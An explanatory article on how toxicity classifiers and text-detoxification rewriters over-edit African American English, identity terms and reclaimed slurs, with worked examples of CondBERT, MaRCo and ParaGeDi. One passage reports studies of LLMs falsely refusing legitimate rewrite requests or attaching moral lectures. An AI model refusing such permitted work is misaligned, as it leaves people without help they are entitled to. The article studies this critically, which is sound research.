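# Dialect and identity-term bias in automatic toxicity rewriting

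## What toxicity rewriting is and which language is at stake

Toxicity rewriting is the automatic paraphrase of an offensive message to remove the offence while keeping the meaning. Researchers mostly call it text detoxification, and they propose it as an alternative to deleting or blocking posts. In *ParaDetox*, Logacheva, Dementieva and colleagues (2022) paid crowd workers to rewrite toxic English sentences by hand. One worker changed "so why would anyone believe this moron?" to "so why would anyone believe this person?", which removed the insult but kept the casual tone and the doubt about the person's credibility.

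The workers were told to remove the offence from each message and keep the rest. Doing only one of these is easy, because returning the input unchanged keeps its meaning and returning a blank message removes the offence. A rewriter is any system that tries to do both, from one that swaps single words to a large language model (LLM) with a one-line prompt. Some messages can't be rewritten this way because their content is insulting as well as their wording. Logacheva and colleagues let workers mark such sentences, for example "Are you that dumb you can't figure it out?", as impossible to rewrite.

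Papers differ on what a rewriter should preserve. *Detoxifying Text with MaRCo* (Hallinan, Liu and colleagues, 2022) aims to keep the non-toxic meaning of the input. PAN's *Multilingual Text Detoxification (TextDetox) 2024* (2024), which describes the main competition in the field, asks for as much of the main content as possible. *Text Detoxification* (2025), which trains a rewriter by reinforcement learning, refers to the original stance and intent. These goals are almost entirely about a message's content rather than its style. One exception is a prompt in *Leveraging Comparable Toxicity Lexicons in Prompt Instructions for Multilingual Text Detoxification* (El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues, 2026), which tells the model to keep both the meaning and the style similar.

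The omission matters because researchers treat the task as a kind of style transfer, in which a system changes a text's style but preserves its content. Logacheva and colleagues count politeness, formality and even the author's profile as style. Dialect fits on that list, so a system trained to preserve content and change style has no built-in safeguard against changing a writer's dialect.

### Rewriting a message and detoxifying a model

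Much of the evidence cited about bias in detoxification concerns a different operation with the same name, in which engineers alter a language model or steer its output so that it generates less toxic text. Hallinan and colleagues point out that any harmless continuation of a prompt is acceptable in this operation, because there is no original message to preserve. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) and *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) both studied this operation and found that it damaged a model's handling of African American English more than its handling of White-aligned English.

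These findings bear only indirectly on rewriters. The rewriter of Hallinan and colleagues and the models of Xu and colleagues both learned what toxic text looks like from comment collections released by Jigsaw, a Google unit, so bias in such labels could affect both. But Xu and colleagues measured how well a model predicts and continues text, and those measurements don't carry over to rewriting. A rewriter starts with the writer's own sentence and can copy most of it, so the damage may be smaller, but any damage alters words that a person actually wrote.

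*Generative Data Refinement* (2025) uses an LLM to rewrite toxic text so that it can serve as training data. If that rewriting removed dialect features, they would also be missing from the next model's training data.

### Two definitions of toxicity

On one view, toxicity is harm or hostility towards people. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026) applies this view in measuring toxicity in the fan communities of a genre of romance games. Its annotators label a post toxic only when a demeaning term describes a person, a group or a character. They would label "the people who made this banner are garbage" toxic, but not "this banner is garbage". Swearing at a product or quoting a slur to object to it is not enough for the label.

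The best-known definition in the field is close to this one but not the same. It comes from Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, which is a model that scores a text for how likely readers are to find it toxic. Its documentation, *How it Works*, calls a comment toxic if it is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and will probably drive somebody out of the conversation. This definition depends on the reader's reaction, and "rude" can include swearing that is aimed at nobody. Perspective will shut down after December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, but *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) uses almost the same sentence in its prompts for labeling comments with LLMs.

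The other view defines toxicity by the words used. El Attar and colleagues define toxic language as text with vulgar or profane content, whether or not it targets anyone. They class their example, "I f*cking love this movie!!", as toxic while granting that it carries no hateful or offensive intent. PAN's 2024 competition likewise covers only obscene and rude vocabulary in sentences that also have neutral content. This restriction is practical because removing a swear word can leave a usable sentence, whereas removing sarcasm or plain hatred of a group often leaves nothing. It also has a drawback. *Combating Toxic Language* (2025), a review of work on software developers' conversations, makes the general point that broad definitions risk flagging benign language and narrow ones miss implicit toxicity. One definition it quotes includes any "swearing or cursing", which would cover a programmer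 who calls a task a pain in the ass.

The choice of definition determines which edits are mistakes. Suppose a rewriter removes a swear word and returns "I love this movie!!" This edit is correct under the word-based definition, but under the harm-based definition there was nothing to remove, and the rewriter has needlessly weakened a fan's enthusiasm. ParaDetox contains many such pairs. One writer praises a ham sandwich as "the good sh*t", which a worker reduces to "good". Another writes as a compliment that a comment "just blew my f*cking mind", and the workers again remove the swear word. They were not misreading their instructions, because the final check in the ParaDetox procedure was whether a paraphrase contained "offenses or swear words", and a friendly sentence with a swear word would have failed it.

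A remark can also be toxic under the harm-based definition without containing a vulgar word. Hallinan and colleagues open their paper with the example "You'll be fine! Just talk like a white person", which implies that other ways of speaking hold people back.

Nobody has settled which of the two definitions of toxicity is right. *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (2025) observes that the same utterance can be toxic in one dataset and non-toxic in another without anyone being inconsistent. Anyone who complains that a rewriter removes too much therefore has to say which definition they are using, at least when the complaint is about swear words or slurs. Neither definition makes a dialect form or the word "Muslim" toxic, so a rewriter that changes these just because they appear is wrong under both.

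### African American English, identity terms and reclaimed slurs

African American English (AAE) is a variety of English with its own consistent grammar. Deas, Grieser and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation*, describe its speakers as many, but not all and not only, African Americans. Three features of its grammar come up repeatedly in work on language technology:

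- Habitual "be" marks something that happens regularly. "He be running" means that he runs as a habit, and he may be sitting down at the moment.
- AAE can omit the copula, the form of "to be" that links a subject to what follows, as in "she at work".
- Negative concord expresses a single negation on more than one word. In "ain't nobody got time", "ain't" and "nobody" together mean that nobody has time.

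A rewriter that treats these rules as errors can change what a sentence means. Changing "he be running" to "he is running", for example, replaces a statement about habit with one about the present moment. AAE also often signals a cultural identity, as *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) notes.

The usual point of comparison is Standard American English (SAE), the variety that American schools and institutions treat as the norm because of its status. Deas and colleagues instead write "White Mainstream English", since "standard" implies that other varieties fall short. Other researchers write "White-aligned English" for a similar category.

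Identity terms are words that name a social group, such as "gay", "Muslim" or "Black". Most of their uses are neutral, as in "my sister is Muslim and teaches chemistry". Reclaimed slurs, which members of the insulted group use among themselves without hostility, are harder for a machine because the words began as insults. "Happy Pride to all my fellow queers" is a greeting when a queer person posts it to friends, but the same noun, spelled the same way, is abuse when shouted at a stranger.

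These kinds of language overlap in real messages. Xu and colleagues worked with pairs of tweets that had the same content, one in AAE and one in White-aligned English. In one pair, the AAE version uses a form of the n-word where the White-aligned version has "this guy".

### Four forms of over-editing

Over-editing means changing words or grammar that carried no offence, or rewriting a text that needed no change. The term is not standard, but people who build these datasets know the problem. *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2025* (Dementieva, Protasov and colleagues, 2025) describes a 15-language edition of the competition. Its annotators were told to delete words only as a last resort, and those who corrected machine rewrites in Hebrew were also told not to over-soften the text or omit key content.

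**Rewriting a harmless text.** Logacheva and colleagues gave workers sentences from collections labelled for toxicity, which a classifier had filtered again, but some harmless sentences still got through. One asks how students of colour can be expected to learn "in such a toxic environment of white supremacy". It complains about racism and insults no one, and workers set it aside as containing no toxicity. It is a false positive, a harmless text that a classifier marks as toxic. Workers had a button for setting such sentences aside, but a rewriter that paraphrases every input will change them when it should leave them alone.

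A rewrite that removes an insult can also change the dialect. In the invented sentence "she at work with that moron", replacing "moron" with "person" removes the insult. Rewriting the sentence as "She is at work with that person" also removes the African American English (AAE) grammar by adding "is". Human editors make similar changes. When rewriting "you gotta admit that was f*ckin hilarious though!", one ParaDetox worker kept "gotta" and another changed it to "got to". "Gotta" belongs to casual English generally, so this example isn't evidence about AAE, but it shows that editors may correct other wording when they remove a swear word.

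A worse outcome is that a rewriter removes the dialect and leaves the offence. Hallinan and colleagues tested several rewriters on "because ain't nobody got time to pick all that cotton", a racist allusion to slavery. Their own system, MaRCo, kept the grammar and removed the reference to cotton. ParaGeDi, an older system that paraphrases the whole sentence, returned "Because nobody has time to pick up all the cotton", which removes the negative concord but keeps the allusion. This is a single example and doesn't show how often such errors occur.

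A rewrite can delete the group that a sentence is about. In El Attar and colleagues' German data, one sentence uses a slur to say that there is not one Black person in sight. The human rewrite replaces the slur with the neutral word for a Black person, so the sentence is still about the same people. MaRCo, however, deleted "black" from "Ugh, I hate living here. There's so many black people around", which leaves a complaint about crowds. It is debatable whether this is over-editing. The hostility is directed at Black people, so no polite version could both name them and keep the complaint, but the output also conceals what the writer was complaining about. The failure is clearer when the group's name carries no hostility and the rewrite still deletes it. Hallinan and colleagues acknowledge that toxic and non-toxic meaning are hard to separate, and that this may risk "minimizing marginalized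 groups' speech".

**Refusing the task.** LLMs sometimes refuse to rewrite a text, which older rewriters did not do. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) asked nine LLMs to detoxify texts from three English datasets. The models refused between about 3% and 32% of the time, depending on the model and the dataset. These figures include full refusals, which return no rewrite, and partial refusals, which return one with a safety warning or a moral lecture attached. Texts about nationality, religion and political ideology were overrepresented among the refusals. A full refusal differs from the other failures in this list because the model edits nothing, but the person who wanted a cleaner version of the message still loses the harmless content along with the offence.

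The 32% at the upper end of that range may overstate the problem, because Im and colleagues call a refusal false whenever the request is legitimate, however hateful the text. That figure comes from HateXplain, a hate speech dataset, and some of its sentences may have no harmless content to save, in which case a human editor would have declined too. ParaDetox is better evidence because people had managed to rewrite its sentences, and the models still refused between 3.7% and 20.1% of the time. All nine models are small or old by late 2026 standards, so the rates may not describe current ones. Refusals have already affected how researchers build training data. *LLM in the Loop* (2025) used GPT-4o mini for its paraphrases partly because it refused less often than GPT-4o, then resent the refused sentences with a longer prompt, and some still came back without a rewrite.

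## How toxicity classifiers learn to penalize dialect and identity words

A rewriter often works alongside a toxicity classifier, which flags messages for rewriting or checks whether a rewrite is clean enough. If the classifier treats African American English or the word "Muslim" as toxic, it can send harmless messages to the rewriter. Researchers have studied this bias in classifiers and in the people who label their training data, but those studies did not test rewriters.

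A classifier learns from comments that people have labelled toxic or harmless. Training raises the weight of any word that tends to appear in comments labelled toxic, whether or not the word causes the offence. A harmless word can gain a high weight through sampling bias, which means that the collected comments contain too many abusive uses of the word. The word then predicts toxicity even if every label is correct. It can also gain a high weight through annotation bias, which means that annotators misread harmless text as hostile and label it toxic.

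### Sampling bias and identity terms

People who abuse gay men use the word "gay", so it appears often in abusive comments. Suppose 10% of all comments in a training set are toxic, but 60% of those containing "gay" are. A classifier trained on this set will make fewer mistakes if it raises the toxicity score of every comment with that word. It will then also score a comment too high when a man mentions that he is gay.

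Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw documented the problem in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2018). They used labelled comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles, and a synthetic test set. Perspective, trained on talk-page comments, tended to give high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man". This happened because many training comments used "gay" as an insult and identity terms in general were disproportionately common in the toxic examples, according to the summary in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019). Dixon and colleagues responded by adding harmless comments that contained the same terms, as *SS-BERT* (2021) recounts.

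*Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues, 2019) reports that toxicity classifiers predicted that "Some people are gay" is toxic and that "Some people are straight" is not. The sentences differ only in the identity word, so that word must account for the different predictions. Models that take more account of context can have the same fault. BERT is a language model that interprets each word using the words around it, yet *SS-BERT* cites work which found that a BERT classifier gave identity terms too much attention and neglected their context.

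Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity*, treat such a dataset as a skewed sample from a fairer one and weight its examples differently in training to undo the skew. This approach makes sense only if the problem is which comments people collected.

Sampling can also lead classifiers to associate a dialect with toxicity. One team built a widely used dataset by searching Twitter for terms from Hatebase, a crowdsourced list of hate speech vocabulary. According to Davidson and colleagues, the search returned too many AAE tweets because some of the terms are common in AAE and appeared on Twitter more often than the rest. Many of these tweets also contained words that annotators tend to mark as offensive.

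### Annotation bias and AAE

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, give the example "I saw his ass yesterday". In African American English this can simply mean "I saw him yesterday", but Perspective gave it a toxicity score of 95%, against less than 10% for the plain version. An annotator who doesn't know the idiom could make the same mistake, and Perspective's annotators had no information about who wrote each text.

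Many annotators probably don't know African American English (AAE). *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) notes that people who don't speak AAE are overrepresented on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Of the workers who labeled one large collection of tweets, 48% were in Venezuela, and Davidson and colleagues question whether all of them understood English well enough.

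Sap and colleagues studied two collections of tweets that crowd workers had labelled. The smaller has about 25,000 tweets marked as hate speech, offensive or neither, and the larger has about 100,000 marked as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these. In both, tweets whose wording resembled African American English (AAE) were more likely to be labelled toxic. The correlation between AAE wording and the label was 0.42 for "offensive" in the smaller collection and 0.35 for "abusive" in the larger.

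The researchers then trained a neural network on each collection and tested it on tweets held back from training. The network trained on the smaller collection wrongly predicted "offensive" for 46.3% of the AAE tweets that annotators had not marked as offensive, compared with 9.0% of the White-aligned ones. It also wrongly classified 7.9% of offensive or hateful White-aligned tweets as harmless, but only 1.1% of those in AAE. The network trained on the larger collection had false positive rates for "abusive" of 26.0% on AAE tweets and 4.5% on White-aligned ones.

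All these rates are calculated as if the annotators' labels were correct. If an annotator wrongly marked a harmless AAE tweet as offensive and the network classified it the same way, the prediction counts as correct, so the actual false positive rate for AAE could be even higher.

Sap and colleagues tested whether information about dialect or race changes how annotators judge tweets. They paid Mechanical Turk workers to judge 1,351 tweets, with five judgements per tweet in each condition. A control group saw only the tweet. A second group also saw the dialect that a model had assigned to it, with an instruction to treat dialect as a clue to the author's race. The researchers asked a third group to consider the author's likely race. The control group judged that an AAE tweet could offend someone in 42.5% of cases, compared with 33.1% for the group given dialect information and 30.1% for the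 group asked about race. The share of judgements in which workers said a tweet offended them personally fell from 26.9% to 18.0% with the prompt about race, but the dialect information made no statistically significant difference.

The tweets were the same in every condition, so the labels depended partly on what annotators knew about the author. The lower figures are not necessarily the right ones. The sample included tweets from the toxic categories, and Sap and colleagues suggest that workers may have held back to avoid seeming prejudiced. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey, warns that such prompts can also feed an annotator's biases.

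In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked which annotators give the high ratings. In one study, 641 people in the United States rated the same 15 posts. Five of the posts were in AAE and had no vulgar words; one began "ain't no problem in cutting ppl off". In another study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six ratings for each post.

Annotators who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as much less racist, with a correlation of -0.57. Annotators' beliefs were only weakly related to their ratings of AAE posts. In the 15-post study, racist beliefs correlated at 0.09 with rating AAE posts as racist, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation, and did not correlate with rating them as offensive. In the larger study, conservative annotators rated AAE posts as somewhat more offensive and more racist. The link between conservatism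 and racism ratings was stronger for posts containing the n-word in its "-a" form.

Black and white annotators did not differ in how offensive they found the AAE posts, which the researchers had not expected. This is evidence against the simplest explanation, that white annotators mislabel posts Black annotators would have understood. It doesn't rule out unfamiliarity with AAE as a cause, because the study analysed annotators' race and attitudes, not their knowledge of the dialect. The experiment that told workers about dialect and race is therefore better evidence of annotation bias than the survey of attitudes.

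Better labels might not be enough to remove the bias. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) argues that a model can learn and even amplify a false link between African American English (AAE) and abuse when its data is perfectly labelled. The paper tries to remove that link during training.

### How TwitterAAE infers dialect

Tweets don't come with a dialect label, so most of these studies rely on TwitterAAE, a corpus of about 59 million tweets that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016) introduced in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*. They collected tweets tagged with a US location and matched each one with census figures for the small area it came from. A statistical model then learned which words are associated with areas that have many Black, white, Hispanic or Asian residents. From a tweet's words, the model estimates how much of the language is associated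 with each group. Researchers commonly count a tweet as African American English (AAE) if its share of Black-aligned language is above 80%.

Blodgett and colleagues checked that the tweets identified this way follow known patterns of AAE. But the method starts from a user's neighbourhood, which is weak evidence about any one resident. Race is also only a rough guide to dialect. In a separate set of tweets by users who had reported their race, Sap and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.21 between the model's AAE score and being African American.

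The dialect model also depends on vocabulary, which risks circularity. If the n-word raises both the model's estimate that a tweet is AAE and a toxicity classifier's estimate that it is abusive, the two scores will rise together even if AAE grammar has no effect on the classifier. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that this may have contributed to their results.

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, tested the dialect model on C4, a large collection of web pages. Three native speakers of AAE found features of the dialect in only 23% of the texts that the model had rated at least 90% likely to be AAE. Many of the others were lists of search terms or artists' names, such as Lil Wayne. The model was built for tweets and may do much better on them, but these errors suggest that it can mistake a topic for a dialect.

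Using tweets with self-reported race, researchers can check for bias without relying on the dialect model. Sap and colleagues ran their classifiers on 5.4 million of these tweets and found that those by African American authors were 1.5 times as likely to be labeled "offensive" as those by white authors. When they used inferred dialect instead, AAE tweets were more than twice as likely to get that label. The disparity therefore isn't just a product of the dialect model. The gap by race could be smaller because many Black authors' tweets aren't in AAE, though the dialect model may also exaggerate the gap by dialect.

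### What unequal error rates do to a rewriter's input

In a hypothetical example, a platform receives 1,000 posts in AAE and 1,000 in SAE, and 10% of each are toxic. Its classifier catches 80% of the toxic posts in both dialects, but wrongly flags 20% of harmless AAE posts and 5% of harmless SAE posts. Every flagged post goes to the rewriter, so harmless AAE posts are sent there at four times the rate of harmless SAE posts.

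| | AAE | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic posts sent to the rewriter | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Harmless posts sent to the rewriter | 180 of 900 | 45 of 900 |
| All posts sent | 260 | 125 |
| Harmless share of posts sent | 69% | 36% |

The classifier is equally good at catching toxic posts in both dialects, yet AAE writers have four times as many harmless posts sent for rewriting. If *p* is the share of posts that are toxic, *c* the share of toxic posts caught and *f* the false positive rate, the harmless share of what the rewriter receives is

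(1 − *p*)*f* / [(1 − *p*)*f* + *pc*].

The share of posts sent for rewriting that are harmless grows as toxic posts become rarer. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive, depending on the category. If 2% of the posts in the example were toxic instead of 10%, 92% of the AAE posts sent for rewriting and 75% of the SAE posts sent would be harmless.

These figures hold for one cut-off only. A classifier gives each post a score, and the platform chooses the cut-off score at which it acts. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) warns that this choice can drastically change the amount of bias measured.

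### Differences in how often people swear

A classifier might flag more AAE posts simply because more of them contain profanity. Suppose that in the invented example, 20% of the AAE posts and 10% of the SAE posts were toxic, and the false positive rate was 5% for both. The classifier would flag 200 AAE posts and 125 SAE posts, a ratio of 1.6, even though its error rates were the same for both dialects.

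The main experiment by Davidson and colleagues can't exclude this explanation, because it compared only how often classifiers flagged each dialect. They trained a simple classifier, based on words and short phrases, on each of five sets of labelled tweets, then ran all five on tweets from TwitterAAE users whose language was mostly Black-aligned or mostly white-aligned. The classifiers assigned nearly every toxic category more often to the Black-aligned tweets. The one trained on the Hatebase collection, for instance, marked 17% of them as offensive, against 6.5% of the white-aligned tweets. Nobody had labelled these test tweets for toxicity, so the researchers could not count false positives.

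The researchers found a large difference in vocabulary. The n-word in its "-a" form appeared in about 2.25% of Black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned ones. To reduce the influence of vocabulary, they repeated the comparison using only tweets that contained this word, and again using only tweets that contained "b\*tch". The table gives the flag rate for Black-aligned tweets divided by the rate for white-aligned tweets, so 1.0 means no difference. All the datasets except Hatebase are named after their creators.

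| Training data and category | All tweets | With the n-word ("-a") | With "b\*tch" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy: sexism | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Waseem: sexism | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Hatebase: hate speech | 2.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Hatebase: offensive | 2.7 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Golbeck: harassment | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Founta: hate speech | 1.8 | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| Founta: abusive | 2.2 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

Most of the gaps shrink substantially and some disappear, so vocabulary probably explains much of the original disparity. It may not explain all of it, since several gaps remain and one grows. Davidson and colleagues concede that they can't rule out real differences in how often the two groups of tweets were abusive. Subject matter may also contribute. Davidson and Bhattacharya (2020) later analyzed the Founta tweets in *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling* and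 found that certain topics were both disproportionately racialized and labelled abusive.

The objection also rests on the assumption that profanity is toxic. Under the harm-based definition, flagging a friendly tweet for a swear word is an error, no matter how common such tweets are. A classifier that reacts to swear words will therefore produce more false positives for a group that swears more in friendly conversation. Sap and colleagues assumed that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another, and admitted that testing this would take a deep understanding of each community's norms about swearing.

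A better comparison would start with posts that annotators fluent in AAE had judged harmless, match AAE and SAE posts by the swear words they contain, and compare how often the classifier flags each group. If it still flagged more of the AAE posts, neither profanity nor a difference in real abuse could explain the gap. Using pairs of sentences with the same meaning in each dialect would also control for topic.

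### Classifiers since 2019

In *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024) tested Perspective, two versions of the open-source toxicity classifier Detoxify, and three sentiment analysis tools. They used 500 tweets, captions from YouTube film reviews, and transcripts of interviews with African American speakers and with white speakers from Ohio. For each text, they counted expressions listed in a dictionary of African American English (AAE) and controlled statistically for swearing, grammar and other features of the language.

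Perspective's scores rose with the number of African American English (AAE) expressions in tweets, film reviews and interviews. Scores from the standard version of Detoxify also rose for tweets and interviews. The other version, Detoxify Unbiased, showed no significant effect on tweets but did show one on film reviews and interviews. Swearing had a larger effect than AAE expressions on Perspective's scores for tweets, but leaving out every utterance with a swear word did not change the results. In one example without profanity, Perspective gave "I can't forget you" a score of 0.04 and "Cant fuhgit you" 0.24, while standard Detoxify gave them 0.03 and 0.76.

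The measure of dialect is weak here too. The white speakers from Ohio used slightly more of the dictionary's expressions per interview than the African American speakers, about 480 compared with 434, so the list must include many expressions that are common outside AAE. This makes it hard to attribute the results for speech to dialect. The researchers also found less bias in the film reviews at a cut-off of 0.55, a level earlier work had suggested for toxicity classifiers.

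Resende and colleagues also looked for pairs of utterances with similar meanings but very different scores. Among 243 such pairs from the interviews, the utterance scored as more toxic or more negative had more AAE expressions in 187 pairs and fewer in 30. This pattern is harder to explain by topic, but the count combines results from toxicity and sentiment tools, and the criterion for similarity was fairly loose.

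In *Data Caricatures*, Deas and colleagues ran web pages through 16 filters that choose training text for language models. Thirteen of the filters, including toxicity filters, were more likely to remove AAE than White Mainstream English. However, the researchers identified the AAE pages with the same dialect model that had performed poorly on C4, so some of those pages may not have been AAE.

Developers can now ask an LLM to judge toxicity instead of training a classifier. The founding studies don't show how an LLM rates AAE, because Davidson and colleagues used logistic regression, a basic statistical method, and Sap and colleagues used a small neural network. Both studies remain the usual references, and *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of bias in moderation, draws on them for its account of dialect. An LLM is trained on far more text than either model, which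 might help it recognize "his ass" as a way of saying "him", but it can also absorb bias from that text.

Perspective API is still running in October 2026, although Jigsaw stopped accepting new access requests after February. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that the model changed over the years without version numbers, so researchers already can't reproduce old results such as the 95% toxicity score for "I saw his ass yesterday". Once the service closes at the end of the year, researchers won't be able to run new tests either.

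## How a rewriter decides what to change

A rewriter has to choose which words to change and what to replace them with. Some rewriters do this in two steps, marking suspect words and then filling the gaps. Others write a whole new sentence. Most rewriters learned to recognise toxic text from examples that people or classifiers had labelled, so biased labels can lead them to edit harmless dialect and identity words.

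The papers that introduced these systems rarely separate African American English (AAE) from other English in their tests. They describe how the systems work in enough detail to show where bias could enter, but not how often it does.

### Masking and replacing words

The crudest rewriter deletes every word that appears on a list of swear words. CondBERT, one of two rewriters that Dale, Voronov and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Text Detoxification using Large Pre-trained Neural Models*, swaps such words for milder ones. The message goes in whole and comes out with a few words changed. To find the toxic words, CondBERT uses a logistic classifier, a simple model that judges a sentence by adding up one number per word:

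log(odds that the sentence is toxic) = *b* + *w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ

Here *w*ᵢ is the weight of the *i*-th word and *b* is a constant. Sampling bias alone can give "gay" a high weight. CondBERT uses the weights as a toxicity dictionary and masks (blanks out) each word whose weight is above a cut-off. The cut-off is half the highest weight in the sentence or a fixed minimum, whichever is higher.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "moron" has a weight of 1.0, "gay" has 0.4 and the minimum cut-off is 0.2. In "my gay cousin is a moron", the cut-off is 0.5, so CondBERT masks only the insult. In "my gay cousin is a teacher", the highest weight is 0.4, so the cut-off drops to 0.2 and CondBERT masks "gay". The biased weight causes a wrong edit in harmless sentences like this one, which are also the kind that a toxicity classifier wrongly flags, because no insult raises the cut-off.

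The language model BERT then suggests words for each gap. CondBERT penalizes any suggestion with a toxic weight, so "gay" is unlikely to return. But CondBERT must still fill the gap, and its choice can be badly wrong. Logacheva and colleagues show it changing "your types of examples are idiotic" to "your types of examples are very interesting".

CondBERT is probably less likely to change AAE grammar than identity terms. The classifier has a single weight for "be", whether the word marks a habit or appears in "to be honest", and the ordinary uses probably far outnumber the habitual ones. It can't assign a weight to an omitted "is". CondBERT is more likely to change AAE vocabulary, because a word that AAE speakers use in a friendly way but that mostly appears in toxic comments has the same high weight wherever it occurs.

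Hallinan and colleagues designed MaRCo to catch subtler offence than a dictionary can, by using two language models in place of the word weights. Both start as BART, a model trained to restore damaged text. The researchers trained one further on a million non-toxic comments from Jigsaw and the other on 100,000 overtly toxic ones. MaRCo hides each word of the message in turn, and both models predict what belongs in the gap. If *P*⁺ is the non-toxic model's set of probabilities for that gap and *P*⁻ is the toxic model's, the distance between them is

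*d*ᵢ = ½ *D*(*P*⁺ ‖ *P*⁻) + ½ *D*(*P*⁻ ‖ *P*⁺),

where *D*(*A* ‖ *B*) = Σ *A*(*x*) log [*A*(*x*) / *B*(*x*)], summed over every word *x* in the vocabulary. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and it is zero when the two are identical. Hallinan and colleagues call *d*ᵢ the Jensen–Shannon divergence, but that measure compares each set with the average of the two, and the formula they print doesn't. MaRCo divides every *d*ᵢ by the mean for the sentence and masks the words whose result is above a threshold.

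The example sentence is "he be actin dumb". The divergences are invented, and the threshold is 1.2. The last two columns show what happens if the toxic comments contain more habitual "be" and the divergence at that word rises from 0.10 to 0.18.

| Word | Divergence | Divided by mean (0.10) | Divergence with more habitual "be" in the toxic comments | Divided by mean (0.12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| he | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
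| be | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.18 | **1.5** |
| actin | 0.08 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.67 |
| dumb | 0.20 | **2.0** | 0.20 | **1.67** |

MaRCo masks only "dumb" in the original case, but it also masks "be" in the altered case. The toxic model was trained on many comments in which "be" follows "he", while the non-toxic model gives "is" or "was" a higher probability. The two models' probabilities for "be" therefore differ enough to put it above the threshold, even though the word itself is not offensive.

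Because MaRCo divides by the mean, it compares each word only with the rest of its sentence. It can therefore mask a word in a harmless sentence even if the two models barely differ on that word. If the divergences for "he be at work" are 0.01, 0.03, 0.01 and 0.01, the mean is 0.015, so "be" scores 2.0 and MaRCo masks it.

A masked word can still survive, because MaRCo chooses each word of the rewrite by combining three models:

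*P*(next word) = softmax(*z* + α₁*z*⁺ − α₂*z*⁻)

Each *z* is a model's raw score for a candidate word, and softmax converts the combined scores into probabilities. The first score comes from an ordinary BART model that receives the unmasked message and is meant to reproduce it. The non-toxic model (*z*⁺) and the toxic model (*z*⁻) receive only the masked version. The designers set α₁ and α₂, which control how much those two models can make the rewrite differ from the original.

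Suppose MaRCo has masked "be", and the ordinary model scores "be" at 5 and "is" at 3. The non-toxic model scores them at 1 and 3, and the toxic model at 3 and 1. If α₁ and α₂ are both 0.25, "be" has a combined score of 4.5 and "is" has 3.5, so MaRCo probably keeps "be". If both are 1, "be" falls to 3 and "is" rises to 5, so the rewrite probably begins "he is" and loses the habitual meaning. Higher values of α₁ and α₂ remove more toxicity, but they also amplify any dialect bias in the two models.

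### Steering a paraphraser

The other rewriter from Dale and colleagues, ParaGeDi, has no masking step. A paraphrasing model reads the message and writes a new sentence one word at a time, while a smaller language model steers it away from toxic wording. In simplified form, the probability of each next word is

*P*(word | message, words so far, non-toxic) ∝ *P*ₚ(word | message, words so far) × *P*(non-toxic | words so far, word).

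The paraphraser supplies *P*ₚ, and the smaller model, which can write in either a toxic or a non-toxic style, supplies the last factor. The smaller model estimates how likely the sentence so far is in each style, and comparing the two estimates gives the probability that the sentence is non-toxic. ParaGeDi produces several candidate sentences this way, and a toxicity classifier then picks among them.

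The steering can change dialect even if the paraphraser would have kept it. Suppose that after "he" the paraphraser gives "be" a probability of 0.5 and "is" 0.4, and the smaller model puts the chance of a non-toxic sentence at 0.6 with "be" and 0.9 with "is". The products are 0.30 and 0.36, so "is" becomes the more likely word. A classifier that scores AAE as more toxic would then add to the effect by ranking candidates in Standard American English (SAE) higher. The smaller model learned its styles from the same Jigsaw comments as MaRCo's two models, as Hallinan and colleagues point out, so the two systems share any bias in those labels.

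The paraphraser can also change dialect without any steering, because it is designed to reword the message, while MaRCo's main model is designed to copy it. A paraphraser trained mostly on standard written English will tend to produce it, whatever variety the message was in. It can also lose the meaning, as when ParaGeDi rewrote "f\*ck you, i wont do what you tell me" as "Fick, I'll do what you say."

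Developers can also use a classifier to steer a rewriter during training. Melnyk, Nogueira dos Santos and Padhi (2018), in *Fighting Offensive Language on Social Media with Unsupervised Text Style Transfer*, trained a model to turn offensive posts into inoffensive ones without example rewrites. Training favoured outputs that a classifier labelled non-offensive and outputs from which the model could reconstruct the original post, which encouraged it to keep the post's content.

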